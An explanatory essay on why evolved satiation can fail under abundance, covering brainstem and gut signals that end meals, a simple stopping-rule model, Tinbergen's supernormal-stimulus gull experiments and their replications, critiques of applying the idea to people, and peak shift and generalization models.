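# Why evolved satiation fails under abundance and supernormal stimuli

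## What is satiation, and in what ways can it fail?

Satiation is the process by which getting more of something reduces the urge to get more of it. It is why a rat stops eating while there is still food in its bowl, and why an animal stops drinking while there is still water in the pond. Feeding researchers often use the word more narrowly. *Satiation and Stress-Induced Hypophagia*, a review of the brainstem's role in eating, uses "satiation" for the process that ends a meal and "satiety" for the state that then delays the next one. The wider sense also covers drinking, collecting and drug use. Satiation can weaken in any of these, and the best-studied cases involve exaggerated artificial stimuli, rich food in constant supply, and addictive drugs.

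Dessert is a mild and familiar case. A person finishes a large dinner, refuses a second helping, and then eats a slice of cake. By this point the satiation signal, the internal feedback (such as stretch of the stomach) that grows with intake and pushes toward stopping, is strong. Incentive pull works against it. This is how strongly an item attracts the person apart from how much he or she has already had, and it is high for cake. The acquisition cost, which is the time, effort, money or danger involved in getting one more unit, is close to zero because the cake is already on the table.

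Minère, Wilhelms and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamic opioids from POMC satiety neurons switch on sugar appetite*, recreated this dinner with mice. The mice fasted overnight and then had 90 minutes with ordinary food, according to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists discover surprising brain mechanism behind "dessert stomach"*. For the next 30 minutes they had either more of the same food or a high-sugar one, and they ate significantly more of the sugary food. The cells responsible were POMC neurons, which are in the hypothalamus and normally reduce eating. When a full mouse eats sugar, these cells release molecules that promote fullness and also β-endorphin, an opioid the body makes, which drives further sugar eating. Blocking the opioid pathway cut sugar intake in full mice but had no effect in hungry ones, according to the Max Planck Institute for Metabolism Research's *Dessert stomach emerges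 in the brain* (2025). The institute reports that fatty food did not activate the pathway, while Dolan reports that it did, but more weakly than sugar. Brain scans of volunteers showed the same region reacting to a sugar solution, which is some evidence that people have the pathway but does not establish that it is why they eat dessert.

### How a meal ends

The earliest feedback comes from the mouth. Ly, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem*, recorded from brainstem cells in mice that were awake and eating. One group of cells became active within seconds of the first lick and went quiet soon after licking stopped. Stimulating these cells during licking shortened the average bout from 111 licks to 23 but did not change the number of bouts. Taste therefore slows the pace of eating, but the activity of these cells during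 normal feeding did not track the total amount eaten.

Stretch of the stomach and gut is a closer measure of the amount eaten. Ly and colleagues found a different group of cells in the same region that responded to stretch, tracked the amount consumed and suppressed appetite for tens of minutes. *Gastrointestinal Vagal Afferents and Food Intake* reports that when experimenters placed a bag in people's stomachs and filled it with 400 to 800 mL of water, people ate less the more water it held.

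However, stretching the stomach does not by itself produce the satisfied feeling that follows a meal. *Gut sensing of food ingredients and interoception‐mediated regulation of feeding* (Iba, Kitano and Iwasaki, 2025) describes a study in which a balloon inflated in the stomach made people feel only full. They felt satisfied, as after a meal, when carbohydrate or fat was also infused into the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Nutrients without the balloon did not have this effect, so the brain apparently combines the two inputs.

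Hormones carry much of the information about nutrients. Cells in the upper small intestine release cholecystokinin (CCK) in response to fat and protein. Its level rises within 15 minutes of eating, and its half-life is only a few minutes, according to *The Gut-Brain Axis, the Human Gut Microbiota and Their Integration*. Other intestinal cells release glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1), the hormone that the newer weight-loss drugs imitate. *Gastrointestinal Distension by Pectin-Containing Carbonated Solution Suppresses Food Intake* reports that its release starts 15 to 30 minutes after a meal. Both hormones act on endings of the vagus, the nerve that connects the gut and other organs to the brainstem.

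The brainstem can end a meal without input from the rest of the brain. Rats still stop eating after surgeons cut the connections between the brainstem and the forebrain. In intact animals, though, signals from the forebrain strongly affect how much they eat before stopping.

Textbooks describe these signals as building steadily through a meal until eating stops. Ly, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in the preprint *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem* by imaging single brainstem cells while mice were fed. When food went straight to the stomach, activity in most cells climbed over many minutes with the amount received. When the mice took the same food by mouth, this widespread climb disappeared, and most cells instead responded in short bursts to food in the mouth and throat. On this evidence, gut feedback still matters but is not the main driver of activity in the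 region during normal eating.

Some signals from the gut promote further eating. Glucose in the intestine activates branches of the vagus nerve that increase the desire for more, without any contribution from the sweet receptors on the tongue. This effect is called "appetition" (Iba et al.). The same mouthful of sugar can therefore strengthen both the desire for more and the satiation signal.

### Why a change of food restarts eating

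Part of satiation is specific to the food being eaten. Sensory-specific satiety is the drop in a food's pleasantness as a person eats it, relative to foods the person has not been eating. Wilkinson and Brunstrom (2016), in *Sensory specific satiety*, had women taste four lunch foods (cheese and crackers, crisps, cookies and cake) and then eat as much as they liked of one. On a 100 mm scale, the rated pleasantness of the eaten food fell by 24.7 mm and that of the others by 3.8 mm. Desire to eat fell by 32.3 mm for the eaten food and 6.6 mm for the others.

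The effect seems fairly automatic. Telling participants whether they could switch to the other foods afterwards did not detectably change it, and an earlier study found it in patients with amnesia who could not remember having just eaten. *Savoring Satiety* repeats the common suggestion that the effect evolved to promote a varied diet.

As a result, people eat more when a meal has many dishes. Wilkinson and Brunstrom cite an experiment in which people ate 60% more over four courses than in a single course. Embling, Pink and colleagues (2021) pooled 30 experiments in *Effect of food variety on intake of a meal* and found that variety raised intake by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. Results varied widely between studies for reasons the analysis could not identify, and the risk of bias was high, so the size of the effect is uncertain even though its direction is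 well supported.

### Meals and body weight

Eating less at each meal does not always reduce total food intake. *Gut-Brain Endocrine Axes in Weight Regulation and Obesity Pharmacotherapy* reports that rats given CCK eat smaller meals but make up the difference by eating more often. Ending a meal and regulating body weight are separate processes, so explaining one does not explain the other.

*Bang-Bang Control of Feeding* (Zanutto and Staddon, 2007) models how satiety signals and the body's energy reserves together control eating. "Bang-bang" is an engineering term for a control that is either fully on or fully off, like a simple thermostat. In the model, eating starts when satiety signals fall below a set point and stops once the delayed effects of the food have pushed them back above it. These signals govern single meals, while the set point depends on energy reserves, so it moves slowly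 and governs intake over the longer run. To test the model, Zanutto and Staddon cut off rats' access to food for one to three hours just as the animals were starting a meal. The next meal averaged 176 pellets, compared with 71 after an undisturbed gap of similar length, and the meal after that was back to normal.

The best-known signal of reserves is leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. Its level rises gradually as fat accumulates and falls within hours of fasting, according to *Starvation in the Midst of Plenty*. People who cannot produce leptin from birth overeat and become severely obese, and treatment with leptin reverses this. *The Role of Leptin in the Development of Energy Homeostatic Systems* (LeDuc, Skowronski and Rosenbaum, 2021) also shows how closely the body usually regulates its energy balance: an adult takes in more than 800,000 kcal a year and on average stores about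 3,000 of them as added weight, less than half of one percent.

However, this regulation resists weight loss much more strongly than weight gain. When leptin falls below a person's own threshold, they get hungrier and use less energy, and this response does not fade with time. A rise above the threshold has very little effect. In one trial, people with obesity received enough leptin to raise its level in the blood more than twentyfold for 24 weeks, but they lost only 2.3 kg more than people on placebo. LeDuc and colleagues interpret this to mean that the system's main function is to prevent fat loss, since starvation threatens survival and fertility.

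### A simple stopping rule

A small formula helps to keep the parts apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no one has fitted it to data. Let the urge to take the next unit be

a − bn − c

where *a* is incentive pull, *b* is the satiation signal that each unit adds, *n* is the number of units the animal has already had, and *c* is the acquisition cost of one more. Intake continues while the urge is above zero, so it stops at n = (a − c)/b.

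| Situation | a | b | c | Intake stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary item, costly to get | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 units |
| Cost removed | 10 | 2 | 0 | 5 units |
| Pull also raised | 16 | 2 | 0 | 8 units |
| Signal also halved | 16 | 1 | 0 | 16 units |
| No signal | 16 | 0 | 0 | no stop |

Intake grows more than fivefold between the first row and the fourth, but the animal still stops. Changes in pull and cost add to the stopping point or subtract from it, whereas a change in *b* multiplies it, so a weakened satiation signal raises intake more when pull is already high and cost is already low. Intake never stops if the pull exceeds the cost and either *b* is zero or *a* grows with intake at least as fast as the satiation signal does. If *a* grows more slowly than that, intake still stops, but later. For example, if each unit adds 1 to a starting pull of 10, with b = 2 and c = 0, intake stops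 at 10 units instead of 5.

Dessert fits the rule reasonably well. The eater has had a large dinner but no cake, so the part of the satiation signal specific to cake is still near zero. Sugar's pull is strong, and according to the mouse results, fullness itself makes it stronger. Getting the cake takes almost no effort. People do stop, usually after one slice.

The rule covers only one bout of eating. It doesn't explain how hunger returns, which requires a model like Zanutto and Staddon's. It also wrongly treats pull and the body's state as independent. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes hungry rats that ran to a place where they could drink milk but only walked to a place where the milk would go directly into their stomachs. The milk met the same need in both places, so the taste made the difference. Hunger in turn makes the taste more attractive.

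### Limits that move and limits that vanish

The term *c* describes the environment, and *b* describes the animal. Either can limit intake, and an observer who sees the animal only under ordinary conditions cannot tell which one does. If one animal has *a* = 10 and *b* = 2, and another has *a* = 4.3 and *b* = 0.1, both stop at 3 units when the cost is 4, so they look equally moderate. Without the cost, the first stops at 5 units and the second at 43, because most of the second animal's restraint came from its environment.

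A limit can also fail in two ways. It can move outward, so that the animal takes more before it stops, as people do when a meal has four courses. Or it can vanish, so that only exhaustion, injury or an empty supply ends intake. If abundance increases further, an animal whose limit has moved will still stop at the new point and leave the surplus, while one whose limit has vanished will continue for as long as the supply and its strength last. A limit that has moved far enough can still do as much harm as one that has vanished, if the body gives out before the animal reaches it.

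Surgery can bring an animal close to the second kind of failure. When swallowed water drains out through an opening in the gullet or stomach, animals drink far more than they need to make up their deficit, and many continue until they appear fatigued, according to *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*. Running water into the intestine at the same time reduces the drinking, more so at higher doses, but does not stop it. The limit may not disappear immediately. *Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet* notes that rats whose liquid food drains from the stomach in the same way at first drink about their normal amount, and drink more only over repeated tests. Past experience of how filling a food is evidently helps to stop intake, and this effect takes time to wear off.

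Outside the laboratory, satiation usually fails because surroundings change. A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one for which the response evolved. The best-known examples come from experiments on gulls. In the formula, a supernormal stimulus raises *a*. Evolutionary mismatch is a broader term for harm or loss of function caused by a difference between a trait's current conditions and those in which selection shaped it. Natural selection acts only under conditions that occur, so a weakness that would appear only under lasting abundance can persist as long as abundance is rare. Henning Fenselau, who led the dessert research, gives a similar explanation for the appetite for sugar, which is that sugar is rare in nature and gives quick energy, so it made sense to eat it whenever it was available. This history is plausible,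 but the mouse experiments did not test it.

The parallel terms in machine learning are training distribution and distribution shift. An AI system's training distribution is the range of situations it was trained in and how often each occurred. Distribution shift is a change that puts the system in situations that were rare or absent in training. For example, an agent might learn to gather items in small rooms, where each item takes effort to reach, and then be moved to a full warehouse. How much it gathered in the small rooms depended on *a*, *b* and *c* together, so a change in *c* alone is enough to make that record a poor guide to how much it will gather in the warehouse.

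## Do animals and people prefer exaggerated copies to the real thing?

A herring gull chick pecks at the red patch on the lower half of its parent's yellow bill, which makes the parent regurgitate half-digested food for it. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied this behaviour by showing newly hatched chicks a series of model heads and counting the pecks at each. In 1950 he and A. C. Perdeck reported that the most effective model was a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its tip. It hardly resembled a gull, yet chicks pecked at it more than at a realistic three-dimensional head.

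Tinbergen's rod experiment became the standard example of a supernormal stimulus. Textbooks often describe it alongside another experiment, in which he changed the colour of the patch on an otherwise normal bill. His reporting of the patch experiment has serious problems, but they do not affect the rod experiment.

### The red rod

Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the rod's advantage statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with a close relative of the herring gull on the island of Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. She hatched the chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent, and tested them at about a day old. Each chick saw a striped red rod 3 mm thick and a flat card model of an adult's head, along with other models that varied between experiments. The table gives the average number of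 pecks in 30 seconds.

| Other models shown | Chicks | Head | Rod | Rod's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A head seen from below | 31 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 27% |
| Heads with one feature of the rod | 22 | 10.4 | 20.9 | 101% |
| Heads with three features of the rod | 22 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 9% (not significant) |

The rod drew about the same number of pecks each time, while the number for the ordinary head varied twofold. Ross-Smith suggests that the chicks pecked more overall in the last experiment, where nearly every model was highly attractive. The rod's advantage therefore seems real, but its size depends on what else the chicks have seen.

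An experiment that changed one feature of the head at a time shows why the rod drew more pecks. Adding white stripes to the head raised pecking from 10.4 to 17.1. A red bill raised it to 13.9, which was not a significant increase, and making the bill longer or thinner had almost no effect. Together, these gains come to about 11 pecks, close to the 10.5-peck difference between the rod and the head. The chicks apparently responded to the sum of simple features, whether or not those features together looked like a gull.

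Ross-Smith also gave ten chicks a direct choice between two red strips of card, one plain and one with three white stripes. When the stripes were 3 mm wide, the striped strip received 16.3 pecks on average and the plain one 1.4. The gap was much smaller when chicks saw one model at a time. A head with a long, thin, red bill but no stripes received 14 pecks, compared with 22 for the rod. The comparison is rough because the models differed, but it suggests that a choice test can turn a moderate difference in attraction into a near-total preference, and that an animal may still respond quite strongly to the ordinary version when it is the only one available.

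Chicks did not always peck more at more exaggerated stimuli. When Ross-Smith showed 54 chicks rods from 1 to 12 mm thick, they pecked most at rods of 3 to 4.5 mm and less at thinner and thicker ones. Strips with stripes along their whole length did not consistently draw more pecks than strips with three stripes. How far a preference can extend beyond familiar stimuli depends on how animals generalise from them.

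It is also unclear what the rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled a parent's bill seen from below, which is how a crouching chick might first see it. Ross-Smith tested this with a card model of the underside of a head, but chicks pecked it no more often than the ordinary side view. She thinks the rod is more likely to resemble food. Young chicks on Flat Holm eat reddish, segmented ragworms, and other researchers had found that gull chicks peeped at models of heads but were mostly quiet when they pecked at rods. Her results could not rule out a simpler explanation, that the rod happens to excite the chick's nervous system for no adaptive reason. If the food explanation is right, the rod is an exaggerated worm, and showing that chicks prefer the copy to the original would require comparing it with a worm rather than a parent's bill.

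### The red patch

Tinbergen's first patch experiment used model heads with yellow bills and patches of different colours. In the results he published in Dutch in 1948, the black patch received more pecks than the red one. He later attributed this to his mistake of presenting the red model more often than the others. After he adjusted the data to correct for this, red came first.

In 2009 Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, compared a surviving summary of the data from Tinbergen's gull experiment with Tinbergen's later publications. The later accounts drifted from the original over time, until they differed substantially on when and how he did the experiment and what he found. Tinbergen came to report that he had shown every model equally often, which was not true. Ten Cate discusses the scientific context of the time and expectancy bias, the tendency of researchers to find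 what they expect, as possible reasons. The gull work also reached a large public. In *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* (1955), Tinbergen mentions letters from readers of his 1953 book on herring gulls and from listeners to his radio talks.

Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate, recalls that Tinbergen had left his data sheets and models behind in Leiden, and that students on ten Cate's course suggested repeating the experiment. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) did so in *Tinbergen revisited*, using copies of the original models and running the experiment in two ways. Red was not the favourite when they showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had actually done, but it came first when they showed all the models equally often. The order of the others did not change. The extra exposure had disproportionately reduced the chicks' interest in the red model. Tinbergen's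 correction was therefore roughly right, although he had not done the experiment needed to justify it.

Retellings easily leave out the condition about equal exposure. Even Acronym Required's *Gulled?* (2009), a blog post about how textbooks simplified the story, reports only that chicks in the replication pecked at red more than at other colours.

When chicks see all the colours equally often, they still prefer red patches. Red is the natural colour, so this preference is not evidence for supernormal stimuli. In the 1948 data, chicks preferred the black patch to the natural red one, which would make black supernormal, but the replication indicates that this result came from showing some colours more often than others. Tests that compare a supposedly supernormal product with its natural counterpart in people face the same problem, because people have usually encountered one far more often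 than the other.

*Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that chicks pecked more at a larger red spot, and that chicks reared by mothers with large spots pecked more intensely. The pecking response is present at hatching, but what a chick sees afterwards can alter it.

### Eggs and beer bottles

Birds sitting on eggs provide clearer examples because the natural object is known. In 1937 Otto Koehler and A. Zagarus offered artificial eggs to ringed plovers, small shorebirds whose own eggs are pale brown with darker spots. The plovers preferred white eggs with black spots, which had more contrast than their own.

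Gerard Baerends and Rudolf Drent published a much larger series of tests on herring gulls in 1982. They put two dummy eggs on the rim of a gull's nest and recorded which one the returning bird rolled in first. The gulls favoured larger eggs over smaller ones, even beyond the natural size, and also favoured green over brown and speckled over plain. Individual gulls tended to favour one position on the rim, so Baerends and Drent measured how much larger the egg in the other position had to be before the gull chose it. They used this to express preferences for colour or speckling as equivalent differences in size. Ross-Smith cites similar preferences for particular egg sizes and colours in oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers.

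A stimulus can be more effective than the natural one without being larger. Cullen (1964) reports in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* that tern chicks pecked more at a red beak with a black tip, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red beak their parents have in the breeding season. Adding a contrasting spot to a beak also increased pecking.

The most famous example outside birds is an Australian beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that males were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Western Australia. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small glass bumps near the base that reflect light in a similar way to the female's pitted wing cases. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted males within half an hour. They saw six males on beer bottles in all, and none on a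 wine bottle of a different brown.

This was a field observation more than an experiment. Gwynne and Rentz did not offer males a choice between a bottle and a female, so they showed that bottles attract males but not that males prefer them. There is better evidence of a preference in the silver-washed fritillary, a European butterfly. Ross-Smith cites work from 1958 in which males responded more strongly when experimenters sped up the flashing pattern of a female's wings beyond what any female can produce.

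In several unrelated species, animals respond more strongly to some artificial stimuli than to the natural ones. The exaggerated features are usually simple, such as size, contrast or speed, and the preference can peak at some level of exaggeration. The size of the effect is less certain, as is the natural stimulus that the red rod exaggerates.

### Are junk food and television supernormal?

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard, made the best-known case that people respond in the same way. In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) she argues that human urges evolved when the things people wanted were scarce, and that modern products exaggerate the cues that trigger those urges. People evolved strong cravings for fat, sugar and salt because all three were hard to get, and junk food supplies them in concentrated form. Television exaggerates social cues such as laughter, smiling faces and sudden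 action. Pornography provides sexual cues without a partner. Barrett extends the argument to the urges to nurture and to defend territory. She also thinks people have an advantage over gulls because they can recognise what is happening and override the urge.

The idea is appealing because people clearly have evolved preferences, and companies have good reason to find out what triggers them. But Andreas De Block and Bart Du Laing raised two objections in *Amusing Ourselves to Death?* (2010), one of them historical. Tinbergen and his colleague Konrad Lorenz explained supernormal stimuli through an "innate releasing mechanism", a supposed inborn device that recognises a simple cue and sets off a fixed pattern of behaviour. Ethologists have since largely given up this explanation, but writers about human behaviour still rely on it. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it weakens Barrett's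 main claim less, because the gull experiments show that simple cues can set off complex responses whatever the mechanism.

More fundamentally, they argue that exploiting the biases of a cultural species differs substantially from exploiting those of other animals, which limits what the concept can explain about people. An incubator chick pecks at the rod without having learned anything about rods. A person who loves blue cheese, chilli or a television series has usually acquired the taste from other people, so a strong liking for an artificial product may reflect only that learning and no inborn bias. Culture also affects how people respond to exploitation. A bird species that falls for an exaggerated egg can change only over generations or through what individual birds learn. People can warn each other, tax a product or make it unfashionable, and its makers can change the recipe within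 months.

Some products may still be supernormal, but popularity is poor evidence of this, since people like many things that are not exaggerated copies of anything. To show that a product is supernormal, researchers would have to identify the natural stimulus that the response evolved for and compare people's responses to the two. They would then have to vary only the supposedly exaggerated feature and find that the response keeps rising past the natural range. Price, effort, advertising and familiarity would have to be equal, since any of these could also explain a preference for the product. A similar result in infants, or in people from societies where the product is new, would make learning a less likely explanation.

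Cola's sweetness is within the natural range. A typical cola is about one tenth sugar by weight, which is less than ripe grapes and far less than honey. But a person can drink a litre of cola in a few minutes for very little money, while getting honey used to involve finding a nest and facing the bees. In terms of the stopping rule, much of the change may therefore be in acquisition cost (*c*) rather than pull (*a*). Foods high in both fat and sugar are better candidates for exaggerated copies because few natural foods are high in both, but that also makes it hard to name the natural food they exaggerate.

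The same difficulty is more acute with television and pornography. Someone who watches television every evening may still prefer the company of friends, but stay at home because seeing friends takes time and planning while television is immediately available. Similarly, a person may use pornography often and still prefer a partner. In these cases the product would be a convenient substitute, not a supernormal stimulus, because the person still prefers the real thing. We cannot tell which explanation is right from hours of use. We could by having people choose between the two when both are equally easy to get, but it is difficult to imagine an experiment that makes a partner as easy to get as pornography.

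Studies of appearance come closer to the design of the gull experiments. Marco Costa and Leonardo Corazza (2006) compared 776 artistic portraits with photographs of people of the same sex and age, and found that the portraits had larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips. When 42 art students drew self-portraits, they also enlarged and rounded their eyes and lips. This is good evidence that artists exaggerate these features, but it does not measure how viewers respond. James Doyle and Farid Pazhoohi measured responses in a cross-cultural study that asked people to rate images. People judged surgically augmented breasts more attractive than natural ones, whatever their size. But a rating is a weaker measure than a choice or an effort to obtain something, and it may reflect fashion and media exposure as well as evolved preferences.

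Recent work on sugar addresses the mechanism. The 2025 dessert experiments compared a sugary food with a much less sugary one, but they did not test whether sweetness beyond the natural range is more attractive than the sweetness of fruit, a claim Barrett's argument depends on.

### A stronger response is not a failure to stop

Most of the gull and beetle experiments did not test whether an exaggerated stimulus makes an animal exceed its usual limits, though people often cite them as evidence that it does. Tinbergen counted pecks, and Baerends and Drent recorded which egg a gull fetched first. An animal can prefer one item to another and still stop taking both. Similarly, a viewer might choose television over conversation every time and still switch it off after an hour.

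The chick experiments could hardly have detected a failure of satiation. Ross-Smith's trials lasted 30 seconds, and the models gave no food, so the chicks could not fill their stomachs by pecking at them. Newly hatched chicks also carry about four days' reserves of yolk, so they were not pecking out of an urgent need to eat. In terms of the stopping rule, the experiments measure something like *a* at the start of a bout, when *n* is zero. They do not measure *b*, the satiation signal. As long as *b* is above zero, a fixed rise in *a* raises the limit without removing it.

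To show that a limit fails, an experiment would have to run until animals given the natural version stop on their own. Both versions would have to provide what the animal is after, such as food, and take the same effort to get. Comparing the stopping points would then show whether the exaggerated version had moved the limit or removed it. Giving some animals a measured amount of the food or other reward beforehand would help identify the cause. If this reduces the response to both versions by the same amount, the satiation signal is intact and only the attraction has changed. If it reduces the response to the exaggerated version by less, that version is also weakening the signal, or its attraction is growing with intake. Feeding trials that give animals unlimited rich food meet some of these conditions.

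The limited evidence from chicks suggests that repeated exposure weakens their response. In two of Ross-Smith's experiments, pecking declined over successive presentations, and in the replication by ten Cate and colleagues, chicks lost interest fastest in the model they saw most often. This is habituation, which differs from satiation because the chick has received nothing, but it shows that a highly attractive stimulus can lose its effect within a short series of tests.

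The beetles are the exception. The males that Gwynne and Rentz watched did not leave a bottle unless someone removed them, and one kept trying to mate while ants bit him. The bottle's stronger attraction could explain part of this, but a simpler possibility is that mating normally ends when the male has transferred sperm or the female moves off, and neither can happen with a bottle. If so, *b* is zero, and the male would persist even if the bottle were no more attractive than a female. Nobody has tested this by giving males a lifelike model of ordinary size and colour, which would also never end the mating.

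## Why does a response keep growing beyond the range in which it formed?

An animal rarely meets exactly the same stimulus twice, so it has to respond to new stimuli based on their similarity to familiar ones. Psychologists study this by establishing a response to one stimulus, presenting others that differ from it by increasing amounts, and plotting how strongly the animal responds to each. The resulting curve is called a generalization gradient. *Odour generalisation and detection dog training* explains that a narrow gradient means the animal distinguishes sharply between the familiar stimulus and similar ones, while a broad gradient means it responds to them in much the same way.

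If an animal has experienced only one rewarded stimulus, its response gradient typically peaks at that stimulus and falls off evenly on both sides. With such a gradient, no copy could draw a stronger response than the original. The gulls and plovers that preferred artificial eggs to their own must have had a gradient of a different shape, and experiments with pigeons in the 1950s showed one way to produce it.

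### Peak shift

In 1959 H. M. Hanson trained pigeons to peck a lit key for food. One group always saw a green key, with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm). For another group the key alternated between this green, which brought food, and a yellower green of 570 nm, which did not. When Hanson tested both groups on a range of colours, the first pecked most at 550 nm. The second pecked most at about 540 nm, a colour that had never brought food but was further from the unrewarded colour than 550 nm was. Psychologists call this peak shift. Hanson gave other groups different unrewarded colours, and the closer these were to 550 nm, the further the peak moved.

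The psychologist John Staddon, in *Stimulus Control and Performance*, explains the shift with two bell-shaped curves. The bird's tendency to peck peaks at 550 nm, and its tendency to do something else, such as pacing, peaks at 570 nm. The two tendencies compete for the bird's time. Subtracting the second curve from the first leaves a peak below 550 nm, because moving slightly below 550 nm weakens the tendency to peck much less than it weakens the competing one. On this account, the birds prefer 540 nm to 550 nm mainly because it looks less like 570 nm.

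Young zebra finches learn from their parents what each sex looks like. D. R. Vos found in 1995 that males preferred a beak colour further from their father's than their mother's was.

The effect is usually modest. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, describe it as a directional but limited preference for unusual stimuli. In experiments reported in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees responded about equally to the rewarded stimulus and to its neighbour on the side away from the unrewarded one, so the peak of their response curve had widened more than it had shifted.

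People can also respond by following a rule. According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, peak shift emerges when conditions make rules hard to use. But following a rule does not necessarily prevent exaggeration. Someone who has concluded "the greener, the better" could keep preferring greener colours, with no peak.

### Rearranging stimulation and adding more of it

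Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed the evidence from psychology and from ethology, the biological study of behaviour. They found that gradients have two main shapes, depending on how the stimulus changes. Some changes rearrange a constant amount of stimulation. When a light shifts from green to blue, for example, some receptors in the eye become less active and others more so. The gradient then peaks close to familiar stimuli, and the response at the peak is not much stronger than the response to those stimuli. Other changes add stimulation, as when a sound gets louder. Gradients for these are often monotonic (they keep rising in one direction), and some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than any familiar one.

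These patterns appear in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans, and are largely the same whether the animal learned the response or inherited it. Ghirlanda and Enquist therefore see no difference in principle between peak shift, which psychologists usually study in learned responses, and supernormal stimulation, which ethologists usually study in inherited ones. If they are right, pigeon experiments can help explain a gull's response to eggs. This is useful because an experimenter can control which colours a pigeon has seen, while nobody knows exactly what a gull's ancestors saw.

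An experiment on rats shows that loudness is not attractive in itself. In 1975 R. C. Huff and colleagues rewarded one group for responding to an 87-decibel noise but not a 78-decibel one, and did the reverse with another group. Both groups responded more as the noise moved from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one, whether that meant getting louder or quieter. Whether an animal prefers more or less of a stimulus therefore depends on which level it has learned to ignore.

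Unlike increases in loudness, some increases in a stimulus do not keep strengthening the response. Gull chicks pecked less at very thick rods, and adult herring gulls consistently chose the lighter of two grey eggs but did not reliably prefer white to darker shades. Real animals come to a test with many experiences and inherited responses, some of which can weaken a response that would otherwise keep growing.

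### The overlap model

In an earlier paper, Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* (1999), proposed a model that produces both shapes from one rule. It represents a stimulus as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each receptor cell, giving the cell's activation. To find the overlap of two stimuli, multiply their activations receptor by receptor and add the products:

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

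Let s+ be the stimulus that the animal responds to and s− the one it ignores. The response index for any stimulus s is then

d(s) = s·s+ − s·s−

so overlap with s+ raises the index and overlap with s− lowers it.

A stimulus that activates the same receptors as s+, but more strongly, can overlap with s+ more than s+ overlaps with itself. Similarity has no equivalent, because nothing can be more similar to s+ than s+ itself. A theory based on similarity to s+ alone therefore predicts a weaker response to every other stimulus.

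To see why the index has no peak at s+, start at s− and move in a straight line through s+ and beyond. Every point on this line has the form

s(x) = s− + x(s+ − s−)

where x is 0 at s−, 1 at s+, and greater than 1 past s+. Since d(s) is the same as s·(s+ − s−), substituting s(x) gives

d(s(x)) = s−·(s+ − s−) + x|s+ − s−|²

The first term is constant. In the second, |s+ − s−|² is the sum of the squared differences between the two stimuli, which is positive whenever they differ. The index therefore rises by the same amount for each equal step in x, and it keeps rising past x = 1. It stops only when a receptor reaches the limit of its range, where the line ends.

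Suppose an animal has two receptors. One responds to the brightness of a lamp and the other to the surrounding room, which never changes. The animal ignores a dim lamp, s− = (0.2, 0.5), and responds to a brighter one, s+ = (0.5, 0.5). An experimenter then shows it a lamp brighter than any it has seen, (0.9, 0.5).

| Lamp | Overlap with s+ | Overlap with s− | Index d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, s− | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
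| Familiar, s+ | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| New | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The new lamp ranks first, although it is further from s+ in brightness (0.4) than the dim lamp is (0.3). The index only ranks responses, so it predicts that the animal will respond more to the new lamp than to the familiar one, but not that it will respond 1.8 times as much. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that such ratios may carry some information about the relative strength of responses, but they say this extension still needs work.

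The same rule produces a peak when a change only shifts stimulation among receptors. In a simple example, a row of receptors is tuned to successive pitches, and each tone activates its own receptor at 0.8 and the two neighbouring receptors at 0.4. These numbers are invented for simple arithmetic. Ghirlanda and Enquist used 50 receptors with smooth response curves. The table gives the index for tones around s+ when the animal has learned to ignore silence, a tone two steps higher, or a tone one step higher.

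| Tone tested | Ignores silence | Ignores tone 2 steps up | Ignores tone 1 step up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps below s+ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 steps below | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 step below | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| s+ | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 1 step above | 0.64 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 2 steps above | 0.16 | −0.80 | −0.48 |

The peak stays at s+ when the ignored tone is two steps away, but moves one step down when the ignored tone is adjacent. This matches the pattern in Hanson's pigeons. Three steps below s+, the index is zero in every column because the tone no longer activates any of the receptors that s+ activates, so the response does not keep growing however far an experimenter changes the pitch.

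In the last column, the lowest value also lies beyond the ignored tone. Norman Guttman found this mirror image, called negative peak shift, in six pigeons in 1965. He first rewarded pecks at 19 colours so that the birds would respond to all of them, and then trained the birds to tell two of the colours apart.

The model's main advantage over subtracting bell curves is that it also accounts for loudness. Combining bell curves can produce a shifted peak, but not a gradient that keeps rising. The model has trouble with some other findings, however. Gradients for the tilt of a line look much like those for colour, yet differently tilted lines overlap only near their centres, so activity in the eye's receptors cannot explain these gradients without further processing. For inherited responses, the choice of s− is also partly a guess. Ghirlanda and Enquist explain the plovers' preference for high-contrast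 eggs by treating the nest background as s−, but they call this explanation provisional because the experiment did not test a range of contrasts.

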